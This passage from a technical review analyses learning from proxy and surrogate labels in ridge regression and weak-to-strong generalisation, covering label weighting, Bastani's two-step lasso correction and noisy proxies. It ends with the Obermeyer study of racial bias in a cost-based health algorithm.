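Ildiz and colleagues also state that training on surrogate labels is equivalent to training on true labels under covariate shift. Specifically, they claim that for any change in the feature variances, some surrogate gives the same risk. In their proof, the standard deviation of feature i changes by a factor r_i, and the surrogate has coefficients p_i = r_i t_i. The label ∑ x_i r_i t_i is then both a surrogate label for the original inputs x_i and a true label for the rescaled inputs r_i x_i.

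The two students fit the same labels, but one uses the inputs x_i and the other uses r_i x_i. Rescaling the inputs changes which interpolator has the smallest norm.

A counterexample shows that the difference matters. Suppose the features have equal variance in use, c = 2, and there is no label noise. As shown above, no surrogate can then bring the risk below half of ‖β*‖². Now suppose that only a quarter of the features affect the true target, and that the training inputs have their usual variance along these features but almost none along the others. There are twice as many examples as relevant features, so a student trained on the true labels recovers β* almost exactly, and its risk is close to zero, which no surrogate can match.

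The two settings are still loosely similar, since both change how much of the training signal comes from each feature. But Ildiz and colleagues use the equivalence to extend their results on learning rates to covariate shift, and that extension needs a separate proof.

### The rate of improvement with more data

The best surrogate lowers the error at a given number of examples. Ildiz and colleagues ask whether it also makes the error fall faster as examples are added. They assume power laws, which often describe real data well: the variance of feature i is i^(−α), and its contribution to the variance of the true target is i^(−δ), with α and δ both above 1. They let the number of features go to infinity and assume that the noise variance shrinks at least as fast as the noiseless error. With true labels, the excess risk is then proportional to

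n^(−(δ − 1)) if δ < 2α + 1,

n^(−2α) if δ > 2α + 1.

The best mask and the best surrogate have the same exponents, so no choice of linear teacher can improve the rate.

This follows from how the recovered fractions change with n. Under the power law, μ is proportional to n^(−α), and Ω approaches the constant (α − 1)/α. Doubling the number of examples therefore doubles the index at which the student recovers, say, half of a coefficient, and it doubles the cut-offs too. For α = 2, the best surrogate exaggerates roughly the first 0.64n features and shrinks the rest, while the best mask keeps roughly the first 0.99n. With less data, the ideal labels depend on fewer features. At every sample size, though, the student only partly learns a band of features around index n, and a surrogate can remove only a fixed share of the resulting error.

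Training on a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, even if the error falls at the same rate. For α = 2 and δ = 1.5, the values in the paper's simulations, the error falls as 1/√n. In the limit of many features and no noise, the formulas give an error of 62% of that with true labels for the best surrogate, and 64% for the best mask. A developer using true labels would need about 2.6 times as many examples to match the best surrogate and 2.5 times as many to match the mask. If δ > 2α + 1, most of the error comes from the few strongest features, and the mask makes almost no difference. The best surrogate halves the error if α = 2, but because the error falls as n^(−4), about 19% more true labels would do the same.

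These rates are a property of the risk formula. The guarantee that the formula matches actual regressions requires every feature variance to stay above a fixed positive limit, but under a power law the smallest variances fall below any such limit as the number of features grows. Simulations with 5,000 features and 50 to 450 examples still show the predicted rates. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ridge-regularised student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's, but the comparison here is with training on true labels.

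### A test on image classifiers

Ildiz and colleagues connect the best mask to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. Their weak teacher is trained on unlimited data but uses only the features that the mask keeps, so it learns the true coefficients of those features exactly. A student trained on this teacher's labels can outperform one trained on the same number of true labels.

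But in this model the student's error is never lower than the teacher's, so a developer who had such a teacher would do better to use it directly. The teacher's only error is the variance that the deleted features contribute to the true target, and the student has that error plus its own. In the example at c = 2, the error is 0.05 for the teacher, 0.129 for its student, and 0.158 for a student trained on true labels.

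The experiment on neural networks gave the opposite result. Ildiz and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The teachers were three small convolutional networks, with about 28,000, 58,000 and 127,000 parameters, trained on the true labels. The student was ResNet-50, a much larger network already trained on other images. They fine-tuned one copy of it on each teacher's predictions and another on the true labels. All three students were more accurate than their teachers, but none was more accurate than the copy trained on the true labels.

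Ildiz and colleagues attribute the failure to beat true labels to the teachers, which do not select features as the best mask does. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no teacher in it selected features that way. The students' lead over their teachers may have simpler causes that the linear theory leaves out. ResNet-50 started with useful features from its earlier training, while the small networks had to learn theirs from CIFAR-10 alone. The teachers also labelled the images they had trained on. Networks are usually more accurate on those than on new images, so the students may have received better labels than the teachers' test accuracy suggests.

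## Regularised students that correct a noisy teacher

The surrogates of Ildiz and colleagues have fixed coefficients. In practice, a teacher is usually a model fitted to a limited number of true labels, so part of its error is random and would change with a different training set. A student trained without any true labels can remove some of this error if it has a ridge penalty or built-in prior information about the task.

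Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so as a stand-in they trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student closed between its teacher and a copy of itself trained on true labels. When a model of GPT-2's level taught GPT-4, the student typically closed about half of the gap on language tasks. For reward models, which predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth.

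### A student that supplies the missing penalty

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out when a student can beat its teacher in ridge regression with features of equal variance. The teacher, with aspect ratio c_t and penalty λ_t, learns from noisy true labels and then labels fresh inputs without adding noise. The student, with aspect ratio c_s and penalty λ_s, fits the teacher's labels, so its β_p is the teacher's fitted vector.

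With unlimited teacher labels, the student returns β_p/(1 + λ_s), a shortened version of the teacher's coefficient vector β_p. The best scaling factor for any proxy is κcosθ = β_pᵀβ*/‖β_p‖², so shortening helps only if this factor is below 1. The formulas of Moniri and Hassani imply that it is below 1 exactly when λ_t is below the teacher's own best penalty, σ²c_t/‖β*‖². At the best penalty, the factor equals 1 and no rescaling improves the fit. When λ_t is above the best penalty, the teacher's vector is already too short, and a positive student penalty shortens it further.

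Take ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1 and a teacher with c_t = 0.5 and no penalty. Label noise adds 1 to the squared length of the teacher's fit, so ‖β_p‖² is 2, while β_pᵀβ* is 1. The best student has λ_s = 1. It halves the fit and lowers the excess risk from 1.0 to 0.5. For other values of c_t below 1, the unpenalised teacher's excess risk is c_t/(1 − c_t) and the best student's is c_t:

| c_t | Teacher without penalty | Its best student | Teacher with the best penalty |
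|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 | 9.000 | 0.900 | 0.588 |

A regularised student removes most of the error of a very noisy teacher, but tuning the teacher's own penalty works better. The teacher's noise is largest in the directions that its training inputs cover poorly, and a penalty on the teacher shrinks the fit most in those directions. The student has only the finished fit and fresh inputs, so on average it shrinks the fit equally in all directions. The student is therefore mainly useful when the developer cannot refit the teacher.

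A developer can also correct a teacher whose penalty is too large, but not by adding a positive penalty to the student. In the example with λ_t = 2, the teacher's excess risk is 0.56, and multiplying its fit by 1.88 lowers the excess risk to 0.44.

A developer who tunes the student's penalty on held-out teacher labels will choose zero, because those labels contain no noise. A student with enough labels then copies the teacher exactly, including its errors. A developer who still has the teacher's training data can choose a better penalty without any new true labels. If the teacher has no penalty and c_t is below 1, its training errors give an estimate of σ², and the noise in ‖β_p‖² is σ²c_t/(1 − c_t). Subtracting this noise from ‖β_p‖² and dividing by ‖β_p‖² gives κcosθ.

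### When the student has few labels

If the student has more labels than features and its teacher has too small a penalty, a small enough positive student penalty λ_s always helps, because the benefit of shrinking the fit grows in proportion to λ_s while the harm grows with its square.

A student with fewer labels than features also misses the part of β_p outside the span of its inputs. It can still beat the teacher, but only with a penalty in a middle range and only if the teacher is bad enough. The exact formula that Moniri and Hassani give for the student's error leads to the condition

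κcosθ < (3 − √(1 − 1/c_s))/4.

(The inequality they print for this case points the other way and contradicts the formula.) The limit falls from 3/4 just above c_s = 1 towards 1/2 as labels become scarcer. At κcosθ = 1/2, the teacher has the same error as always predicting zero. With very few labels, a student can therefore beat only a teacher that is at best slightly better than predicting zero.

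One of the paper's simulations has 500 features, a teacher trained on 2,000 examples with σ² = 4, and a student trained on 416 labels. The teacher's best penalty is λ_t = 1, but a student can beat the teacher only if λ_t is below about 0.33. In the earlier example with c_t = 0.5, κcosθ is 1/2, so some student beats the unpenalised teacher at any c_s. The student's lowest excess risk is 0.57 with two teacher-generated labels per feature, 0.66 with one, and 0.79 with one label for every two features.

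### A student with prior knowledge

No ridge student can beat a teacher with the best penalty if both penalise all directions equally. Moniri and Hassani therefore also consider weighted ridge regression, in which the penalty depends on the direction. Their student knows one direction from earlier training and, in the limit of many features, applies no penalty along it. How closely this direction matches that of β* is measured by ζ, which lies between 0 and 1. They interpret the direction as one that a neural network has learned in its first layer before it sees the teacher's labels.

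The next table gives the excess risk of the best such student for the example with c_t = 0.5 and unlimited teacher labels.

| ζ | Teacher with the best penalty (risk 0.414) | Teacher without penalty (risk 1.000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0 |

The student now has lower error than even the tuned teacher. For large ζ, it does better when trained on the unpenalised teacher, so choosing the teacher with the lower error gives the worse student. This happens because the teacher's noise is spread over all d directions, so any single direction contains almost none of it. When ζ = 1, the best student penalises every direction other than β* so heavily that it keeps only the teacher's component along β*. That component is correct for the unpenalised teacher, but the tuned teacher has shrunk it to 0.586 of its true size, which leaves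 an error of 0.414² = 0.172.

Most of this gain comes from the student's prior information about β*. With ζ = 1, only one number is missing, the length of β*, and the teacher's labels supply it. With ζ = 0.5, the prior information lowers the error of the tuned teacher by less than 2%.

Moniri and Hassani also study a nonlinear case, in which the true target is the sum of an easy and a hard function, each depending on one direction of the input. A randomly initialised teacher network learns the easy direction but not the hard one from one step of gradient descent. The student network has already learned the hard direction in earlier training, and one step on the teacher's labels adds the easy direction without erasing the hard one. The theorem shows which directions the student's weights respond to but does not give the student's error. Longer training on the teacher's labels could erase the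 hard direction.

### When the student's error falls at a faster rate

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Wu and colleagues ask whether a regularised student can improve faster than its teacher as the amount of true data grows. Ildiz and colleagues had found that no linear surrogate gives unregularised students a better rate than true labels do.

Wu and colleagues use random-feature models. Such a model computes p functions of the input with fixed, randomly drawn weights, then fits a linear combination of them by ridge regression. It resembles a two-layer neural network whose first layer is never trained. The features vary along uncorrelated components, which follow the same power laws as in the work of Ildiz and colleagues: component k has variance k^(−α) and contributes k^(−(1+2αr)) to the variance of the true target, where α is the capacity exponent and r > 0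 is the source exponent. A larger r means that the target depends more on the strongest components.

Ignoring constants, a ridge fit learns the components up to a cut-off K and shrinks the rest almost to zero. The cut-off is the smallest of n, p and λ^(−1/α). If the model has many random features and r is at most 1, its excess risk on noisy true labels is roughly

σ²K/n + K^(−2αr).

The first term is the noise that the model picks up in K components, and the second is the part of the target beyond the cut-off. The two are balanced when K is about n^(1/(1+2αr)), and the risk then falls as n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)). No method can guarantee a faster rate for targets of this kind. (For r above 1, ridge regression only reaches the rate for r = 1.)

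Suppose α = 2 and r = 1/2, so that the risk is roughly σ²K/n + 1/K². A teacher with at least n features and a penalty of at most n^(−2) has a cut-off K of about n. It fits noise in so many components that its error does not fall with more data. Suppose this teacher then labels n fresh inputs for a student with at least n^(1/3) features and a penalty of n^(−2/3), which give a cut-off of n^(1/3). The student keeps the strong components, in which the teacher has little noise, and discards most of the others. Its error therefore falls as n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data reduces it to about a quarter.

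Wu and colleagues prove that this variance reduction can improve the rate whenever noise dominates the teacher's error. The student needs enough labels of its own, because the teacher's noise beyond the student's cut-off acts as label noise. In the example, n labels are enough to reach the best rate. With fewer labels, the student's error can still fall faster than the teacher's if the number of labels grows faster than the student's cut-off.

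Wu and colleagues also find cases of bias reduction, where the student improves the rate even when the teacher's labels have no noise. In these cases the teacher has too few random features. Each feature mixes many components, so the teacher cannot adjust one component without disturbing others. The resulting error depends on which features the teacher drew and is largest near the teacher's cut-off. To filter out this error, the student needs a lower cut-off than the teacher. It also needs more features than the teacher, or it would introduce a similar error of its own, and r must be above 1/2.

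For example, let α = 2 and r = 1, and give the teacher n^0.3 features and a small penalty. The part of the target beyond the teacher's cut-off would cause an error of only n^(−1.2), but the mixing of components raises the error to n^(−0.6). A student with n features, n teacher labels and a penalty of n^(−0.4) has a cut-off of n^0.2, and its error falls as n^(−0.8).

In both mechanisms, the student must have a lower cut-off than the teacher. The "strong" student improves on the teacher by learning fewer components, even when it has more features. Its exponent is never better than that of a teacher with the best penalty and enough features. In the two examples, such a teacher would reach n^(−2/3) and n^(−0.8), the same rates as the students.

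These rates come from a formula for the student's error that Wu and colleagues prove is approximately right. For the teacher, they cite a theorem that bounds the formula's relative error, so the formula remains useful as the risk tends to zero. Their own theorem for the student bounds only the absolute error, and this bound falls no faster than n^(−1/2), which is too slow to confirm a rate of n^(−2/3). The theorem does cover some cases in which the student improves the rate, with r close to 0 and α close to 1, but even the best error falls very slowly in those cases. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a relative bound also holds for students. In simulations with 20,000 components, the errors matched the predicted rates for both mechanisms, and no student they tried improved on the rate of a tuned teacher. The formula also matched errors measured on MNIST images.

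### Which errors a student can remove

Moniri and Hassani train their teachers on labels with the right coefficients and independent noise, as do Wu and colleagues. The teacher's error comes from limited data, a poorly chosen penalty or too few features, and a developer could in principle remove all three causes. Neither paper includes the persistent error that arises when the labels measure something other than the true target. Even if the video site's teacher learned to predict minutes watched perfectly, it would still get enjoyment wrong.

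An ordinary ridge student treats noise and proxy error alike. Suppose that a teacher has learned a proxy β_p = β* + δ perfectly, where δ is orthogonal to β* and has the same length. With ‖β*‖² = 1, the teacher's excess risk is 1.0 and κcosθ is 1/2, as for the noisy teacher above, so the best student again has a risk of 0.5. But the developer cannot find the right penalty from the teacher's training data, because those data can be used to estimate the teacher's noise, which is zero here, but not δ. Averaging many teachers trained on separate data would remove noise but leave δ unchanged.

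Students that keep only certain directions can correct a noisy teacher because noise is spread over many directions while the true signal is concentrated in a few. But a persistent error can lie in the directions that the student keeps. If a teacher doubles every true coefficient, the student with ζ = 1 reproduces the whole error. In the random-feature example with r = 1/2, if the coefficient of the strongest component is 50% too large in the labels, an error of 0.25 remains however much data the teacher and student have.

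Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on features extracted from a language model, and each teacher used only some of the features available to its student. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels. They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student came close to that teacher's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

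Adding the teacher's answer to every question, which made copying trivial, produced a similar result in full language models. The average share of the gap that students closed fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

Without such help, students still copied some of their teachers' errors, especially late in training. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping early limits how closely a model fits its labels, much as a ridge penalty does. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest closed another 15 percentage points of the gap. Choosing the stopping point with the teacher's labels lost 10 of those points, so the teacher's labels were a poor guide here as well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives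 error bounds for classification that also support not training too long on a weak teacher's labels. The bounds show that the student's error depends on how accurate the teacher is and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also gave students an extra training objective that rewards confidence in their own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The method relies on the student having already learned much of the task in earlier training, as weighted ridge regression relies on a known direction.

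In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the teachers. Language models learn from human text and may become very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make those mistakes easy to copy.

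## Many proxy labels and a few true ones

In the settings so far, the developer used a few true labels mainly to set a single number, such as a ridge penalty. The developer can also use them to find which of the proxy's coefficients are wrong. How much of the proxy's error they correct depends on how the developer combines them with the proxy labels and whether that error is concentrated in a few features.

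With 100 features of equal variance and label noise of variance 1, least squares on 200 true labels has c = 0.5 and an excess risk of 1. Least squares on 10,000 proxy labels has c = 0.01, so its excess risk is 0.01 plus the proxy gap. If the gap is 0.5, the total is 0.51.

### Weighting the two kinds of labels

The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two fits. Call their excess risks A = 1 and B = 0.51. If the proxy fit gets weight w, the average has an excess risk of

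(1 − w)²A + w²B,

which is smallest at w = A/(A + B) = 0.66, where it equals AB/(A + B) = 0.34. This is a clear improvement, but a limited one, because AB/(A + B) is never less than half of the smaller risk.

A developer can also pool the labels and run one regression. Without weights this hardly helps. Since 98% of the labels are proxy labels, the excess risk is about 0.49. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, therefore give each dataset its own weight and minimise

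((1 − w)/n_t)‖Y_t − X_t b‖² + (w/n_p)‖Y_p − X_p b‖²,

where the subscripts t and p stand for true and proxy. They point out that plentiful surrogate data act as a regulariser. In linear regression the second term becomes w‖b − β_p‖²_Σ plus a constant, so for features of equal variance the method is ridge regression that shrinks the fit towards β_p instead of towards zero. The earlier ridge formulas apply, with the gap in place of ‖β*‖². In the example, the best w is about one half, which makes each true label count about 50 times as much as a proxy label, and the excess risk is 0.28.

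With tuned penalties, plentiful proxy labels are therefore worth having if β_p is closer to β* than zero is, because shrinking towards β_p then beats shrinking towards zero. For equal variances, this is the condition κcosθ > 1/2 from the section on ridge regression.

Jain and colleagues report that surrogate data can help even when they are unrelated to the true target. They connect this with Stein's paradox, the result that shrinking an estimated mean towards an arbitrary point by a well-chosen amount lowers its expected error in three or more dimensions. One of their simulations has 500 features and 1,000 true labels, and β* and β_p are at right angles and have length one. The ridge penalty is close to zero, so true labels alone give an excess risk of about 1. According to the ridge formulas, adding unlimited surrogate data with the best weighting lowers this to 0.56. The unrelated data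 help here only because they take the place of an ordinary ridge penalty, which would lower the excess risk further, to 0.41, using the true labels alone.

For ridge regression on equal-variance Gaussian features, Jain and colleagues prove an exact limit for the error of weighted pooling when the two datasets together have more labels than features. The measured error is close to this limit for all weights at once, except those near 0 and 1 if either dataset is small, so a developer can safely choose the weight on held-out true labels. They also propose an approximate formula that predicts the error of a mixture from the errors of models trained on each source alone. The formula worked well for film reviews supplemented with reviews from another site, and for gene-expression data from female cancer patients supplemented with data from male patients.

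### Estimating the difference

Weighting treats all coefficients alike. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, starts from the idea that a proxy often goes wrong in a few features and is right about the rest. Travellers, for example, click on expensive hotels that they would not book, but otherwise their clicks and bookings may depend on the same things. Write δ = β* − β_p for the difference, and suppose that only s of its d entries are nonzero. The method has two steps:

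1. Fit the proxy labels by least squares, which gives β̂_p.
2. Choose the vector b that minimises (1/n_t)‖Y_t − X_t b‖² + λ‖b − β̂_p‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The second step amounts to subtracting the proxy model's predictions from the true labels and fitting what is left with the lasso. This regression method penalises the absolute values of coefficients instead of their squares, so unlike ridge it sets small coefficients to exactly zero. The result therefore keeps the proxy's coefficients except where the true labels give clear evidence against them. This step uses the proxy's coefficients but not the data they were fitted to, so a hospital can correct a published risk score without access to the patient records behind it.

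The next table gives the excess risk in the example when the same gap of 0.5 is spread evenly over different numbers of features. The two-step values come from the standard high-dimensional limit for the lasso, with the best penalty in each case.

| Features with a wrong coefficient | Average of the two fits | Weighted labels | Two-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
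| 20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

With 200 true labels, the noise in each estimated difference is around 0.07. If five coefficients are wrong, each is off by 0.32, well above the noise. Each is off by only 0.07 if all 100 are wrong, and the lasso cannot separate these errors from noise. It still improves on the proxy alone, but both forms of weighting do better. The lasso does about as well as weighted labels when the coefficients of about 20 features are wrong.

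### What the theory guarantees

Bastani's error bound rests on three assumptions besides well-behaved noise. The absolute values of the true coefficients have a bounded sum. The proxy inputs cover every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue ψ of their sample covariance matrix is positive, which requires at least as many proxy labels as features. Finally, the true-labelled inputs must satisfy a compatibility condition: if S is the set of features with wrong coefficients, there is a φ > 0 such that

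‖u_S‖₁² ≤ (s/φ²) uᵀΣ̂_t u

for every vector u whose entries outside S have a combined absolute size of at most three times those inside S. In other words, a correction concentrated on the wrong features must visibly change the predictions for the true-labelled examples. This can hold even when there are fewer true labels than features.

Under these assumptions, the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients is below

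5λ(1/(4ψ²) + 1/ψ + s/(2φ²))

except with a probability of at most

2d·exp(−λ²n_t/(200σ_t²)) + 2d·exp(−λ²n_p/(2d²σ_p²)).

A larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold but weaker. With a suitable λ, the expected error compares with that of simpler methods as follows, ignoring constants and, in the last row, logarithms:

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Least squares on true labels | at least dσ_t/√n_t |
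| Least squares on proxy labels | at least ‖δ‖₁ + dσ_p/√n_p |
| Average of the two fits, or weighted labels | at least the smaller of the two above |
| Two-step correction | at most the larger of sσ_t/√n_t and sdσ_p/√n_p |

To reach a given error below ‖δ‖₁, the simpler methods need true labels in proportion to d², while the two-step method needs them in proportion to s²(log d)². Bastani describes this as exponentially less true data. The two-step method still needs many proxy labels, in proportion to s²d².

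The bound describes how the error grows but is of little use for estimating its size. In the example with one wrong coefficient, with ψ and φ set to 1, the bound on the summed error exceeds 28 for every λ at which it holds with positive probability, while least squares on the true labels alone has a summed error of about 8. The lower bounds ignore constant factors, so they still allow gains that matter in practice. In the example, weighting the labels nearly halved the excess risk. Bastani proves the lower bounds using training inputs that are exactly uncorrelated, and for such inputs weighting the labels and averaging the fits are the same method.

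In Bastani's simulations with 100 features, 150 true labels and 1,000 proxy labels, the two-step method did nearly as well as a benchmark given δ in advance when about a tenth of the coefficients were wrong. When all of them were wrong, it did only slightly better than weighted labels. This small advantage is consistent with the table above because the simulated features were correlated. With equal-variance features and normally distributed differences, the lasso cannot beat well-tuned weighted labels when proxy data are plentiful.

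### Hotel bookings and diabetes

Bastani tested the method on 2.2 million hotel listings that the travel site Expedia had shown to customers in random order. Clicks were the proxy and bookings were the true target. Logistic regressions on the full data, with 15 features, gave nearly the same coefficients for both, except that a high price discouraged bookings far more than it discouraged clicks. This supports the assumption that the two sets of coefficients differ sparsely, at least for these features.

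With the full data, nobody needs a proxy. To imitate scarcity, Bastani drew 100 random samples of 10,000 listings and held out half of each for testing. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random booked listing above a random unbooked one. Weighted labels were the best of the simpler methods, and the two-step method closed half of the remaining distance to a model trained on the full data. It identified price as a source of error in roughly 70% of the samples. (The paper gives click and booking rates of 0.05% and 0.005%, but these are probably fractions misprinted as percentages, since a footnote says that 99.4% of users book nothing. At that rate, each training half contained about 30 bookings.)

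The second test was predicting diabetes from about 100 features. The true labels came from 301 patients of a medium-sized healthcare provider, half of them held out for testing, and the proxy labels came from 980 patients of two larger providers. Here the proxy was the same diagnosis in a different population, so both the inputs and the coefficients differed. The two-step method again had the highest AUC, and Bastani calls the margin significant.

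The corrections often involved two diagnosis codes. The larger providers had recorded impaired fasting glucose for 4.6% of patients and the target provider for 0.6%. For obesity, the figures were 5.6% and 0.9%, although body mass index did not differ significantly between the groups. A physician suggested that doctors at the target provider may be reluctant to ask patients to fast, and that coding staff differ in what they record. The explanation is plausible, but 0.6% and 0.9% of the target provider's 301 patients are only about two and three people, too few to learn much about how either code relates to diabetes there.

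### Pooling without a penalty

Weights have no effect on a minimum-norm interpolator, because it fits every label exactly, whatever the weight. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, work out when such a model gains from adding proxy labels to true ones. Let n = n_t + n_p be smaller than d, and c = d/n. For features of variance one, the excess risk is

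(1 − 1/c)‖β*‖² + σ²/(c − 1) + [n_p(d − n_p)/(d(d − n))]·‖β_p − β*‖².

The first two terms are the risk of training on n true labels. The third is the error added by the gap, and it depends on the gap's size but not its direction. Its factor can exceed 1. With 600 features and 300 proxy labels, the factor is 0.75 if there are 100 true labels and 15 if there are 290. It grows because the model has to fit two sets of labels that contradict each other, and near n = d this requires very large coefficients, as with label noise.

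Adding the 300 proxy labels to the 100 true ones helps only if ‖β*‖²/σ² is above 3.6. Below that, even a perfect proxy does harm, because the extra labels move the model towards the peak at c = 1. If the ratio is 5, the gap must be smaller than 19% of ‖β*‖² for pooling to help. Without noise, the limit would be 67%. Song and colleagues show how to estimate both ratios from the data to decide whether to pool. They also derive the exact risk of a two-step method that starts from the pooled interpolator and corrects it with held-out true labels.

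A well-chosen ridge penalty would remove the harm from a perfect proxy. As Song and colleagues note, predicting zero can beat both interpolators when the noise is strong. In that case, comparing the interpolators has little practical value.

### Does the gap leave an error floor?

If a developer keeps collecting true and proxy labels in constant proportions and pools them without weights, least squares approaches (1 − p)β* + pβ_p, where p is the share of proxy labels. The excess risk approaches p² times the proxy gap. In the example, where p = 0.98, the excess risk never falls below 0.48.

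*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studies this floor for synthetic data, which is data generated by another model. It splits the test error of a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data into bias, variance and a third term caused by the synthetic data. The third term persists unless the synthetic share tends to zero. It generally harms larger models more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

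Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show that the floor depends on the order of the training examples. They study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and adjusts the coefficients after each one. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the error again has a floor proportional to p² times the gap. If all the synthetic examples come first, the floor disappears, even with the same share of synthetic data. The synthetic data then affect only the starting point for training on the real data, and training on enough real examples erases their influence.

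Unlimited real data would remove the error without any synthetic data, so removing the floor does not make the synthetic data useful. For a limited number of real examples, Li and Zou show that training on synthetic data first helps if and only if it provides a starting point that leaves less error than the original one after the same updates on real data. Real examples slowly correct errors in directions with little variance, so these errors matter more than their initial effect on the predictions would suggest. If the features are Gaussian with equal variance, training would otherwise start from zero, and synthetic labels are plentiful, the condition is again that β_p is closer to β* than zero is.

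Tuning the weight also removes the floor. As the number of true labels grows, the A in AB/(A + B) tends to zero, and so do the best weight on the proxy and the excess risk. The floor arises when the proxy labels have the same influence no matter how many true labels there are.

### Many noisy proxies

Online platforms often record dozens of proxies for the same thing, such as clicks, session lengths and items added to a basket. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) combines them as inputs to a regression, not as training labels, to estimate how a change to a product affects a long-term outcome, such as customer spending. The model assumes that the change acts on a few hidden quantities, such as satisfaction, that these determine the outcome, and that each proxy is a weighted sum of them plus an error.

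The method needs two datasets. In one, the developer observes both the proxies and the long-term outcome, and fits a ridge regression of the outcome on the proxies. The other is a short randomised experiment that measures how the change being tested affects each proxy. The estimated long-term effect is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by its proxy's regression coefficient. The method assumes that the dataset with long-term outcomes is the larger one, so true labels are not scarce here.

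Noise in the proxies makes the regression understate their importance. If the hidden quantities have variance σ_S², each proxy error has variance σ_E², and k measures how strongly the proxies as a group reflect each hidden quantity, the estimate falls short of the true effect by a fraction

(σ_E² + λ)/(kσ_S² + σ_E² + λ).

If all proxies measure a single hidden quantity equally well, k is the number of proxies. When σ_S² = σ_E² = 1 and the penalty is negligible, the shortfall is 50% with one proxy, 14% with six and 3% with thirty.

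The formula assumes that the errors are independent across proxies and have equal variance, so they cancel. Suppose a fifth of each proxy's error variance comes from one shared source. For example, clicks and session lengths might both rise when a page is confusing. With one hidden quantity and equally good proxies, the shortfall never drops below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, however many proxies the platform adds. That figure also assumes that the change to the product does not affect the shared error. If the change makes the page more confusing, the proxies rise without any gain in satisfaction, and the method may overstate the benefit.

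Lal and colleagues did include correlated errors in their simulations, and ridge regression still came close to the estimate from directly observed outcomes as they added proxies. This may be because their proxies measured the hidden quantities to different degrees. With enough proxies, a regression can filter out a shared error that affects the proxies in a different pattern than the hidden quantities do, but no number of proxies is enough if the two patterns are the same.

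They also applied the method to a California job-assistance experiment from the 1980s, which followed welfare recipients for nine years. Since the long-term employment effect is known, they could check the estimates against it. Ridge estimates moved closer to the known effect when they used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and when they used earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment. Ordinary least squares estimates did not improve with the additional measures.

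## Health costs used as a stand-in for health needs

True labels were scarce in the previous section, but hospitals in the United States often have records of both what their patients cost and how ill they are. Even so, the usual algorithms for choosing patients for extra care predict only cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the consequences of predicting only cost for one widely used algorithm.

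### The algorithm and the data

The extra care comes from high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems try to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Government Technology identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

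The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It does not use race. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

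In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that developers use cost because it summarises a patient's needs efficiently and many datasets contain it in a form that needs no cleaning. Cost also fits one purpose of the programmes, which is to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. To measure need separately from cost, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year for which the algorithm had predicted costs. They also used laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

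### Sicker patients at the same score

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier medical studies to estimate that the difference in blood pressure corresponds to 7.6% higher mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to 30% higher mortality. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern in a national survey. In the group with the highest spending, average spending was slightly higher for Black people than for White people, but the Black people were considerably sicker.

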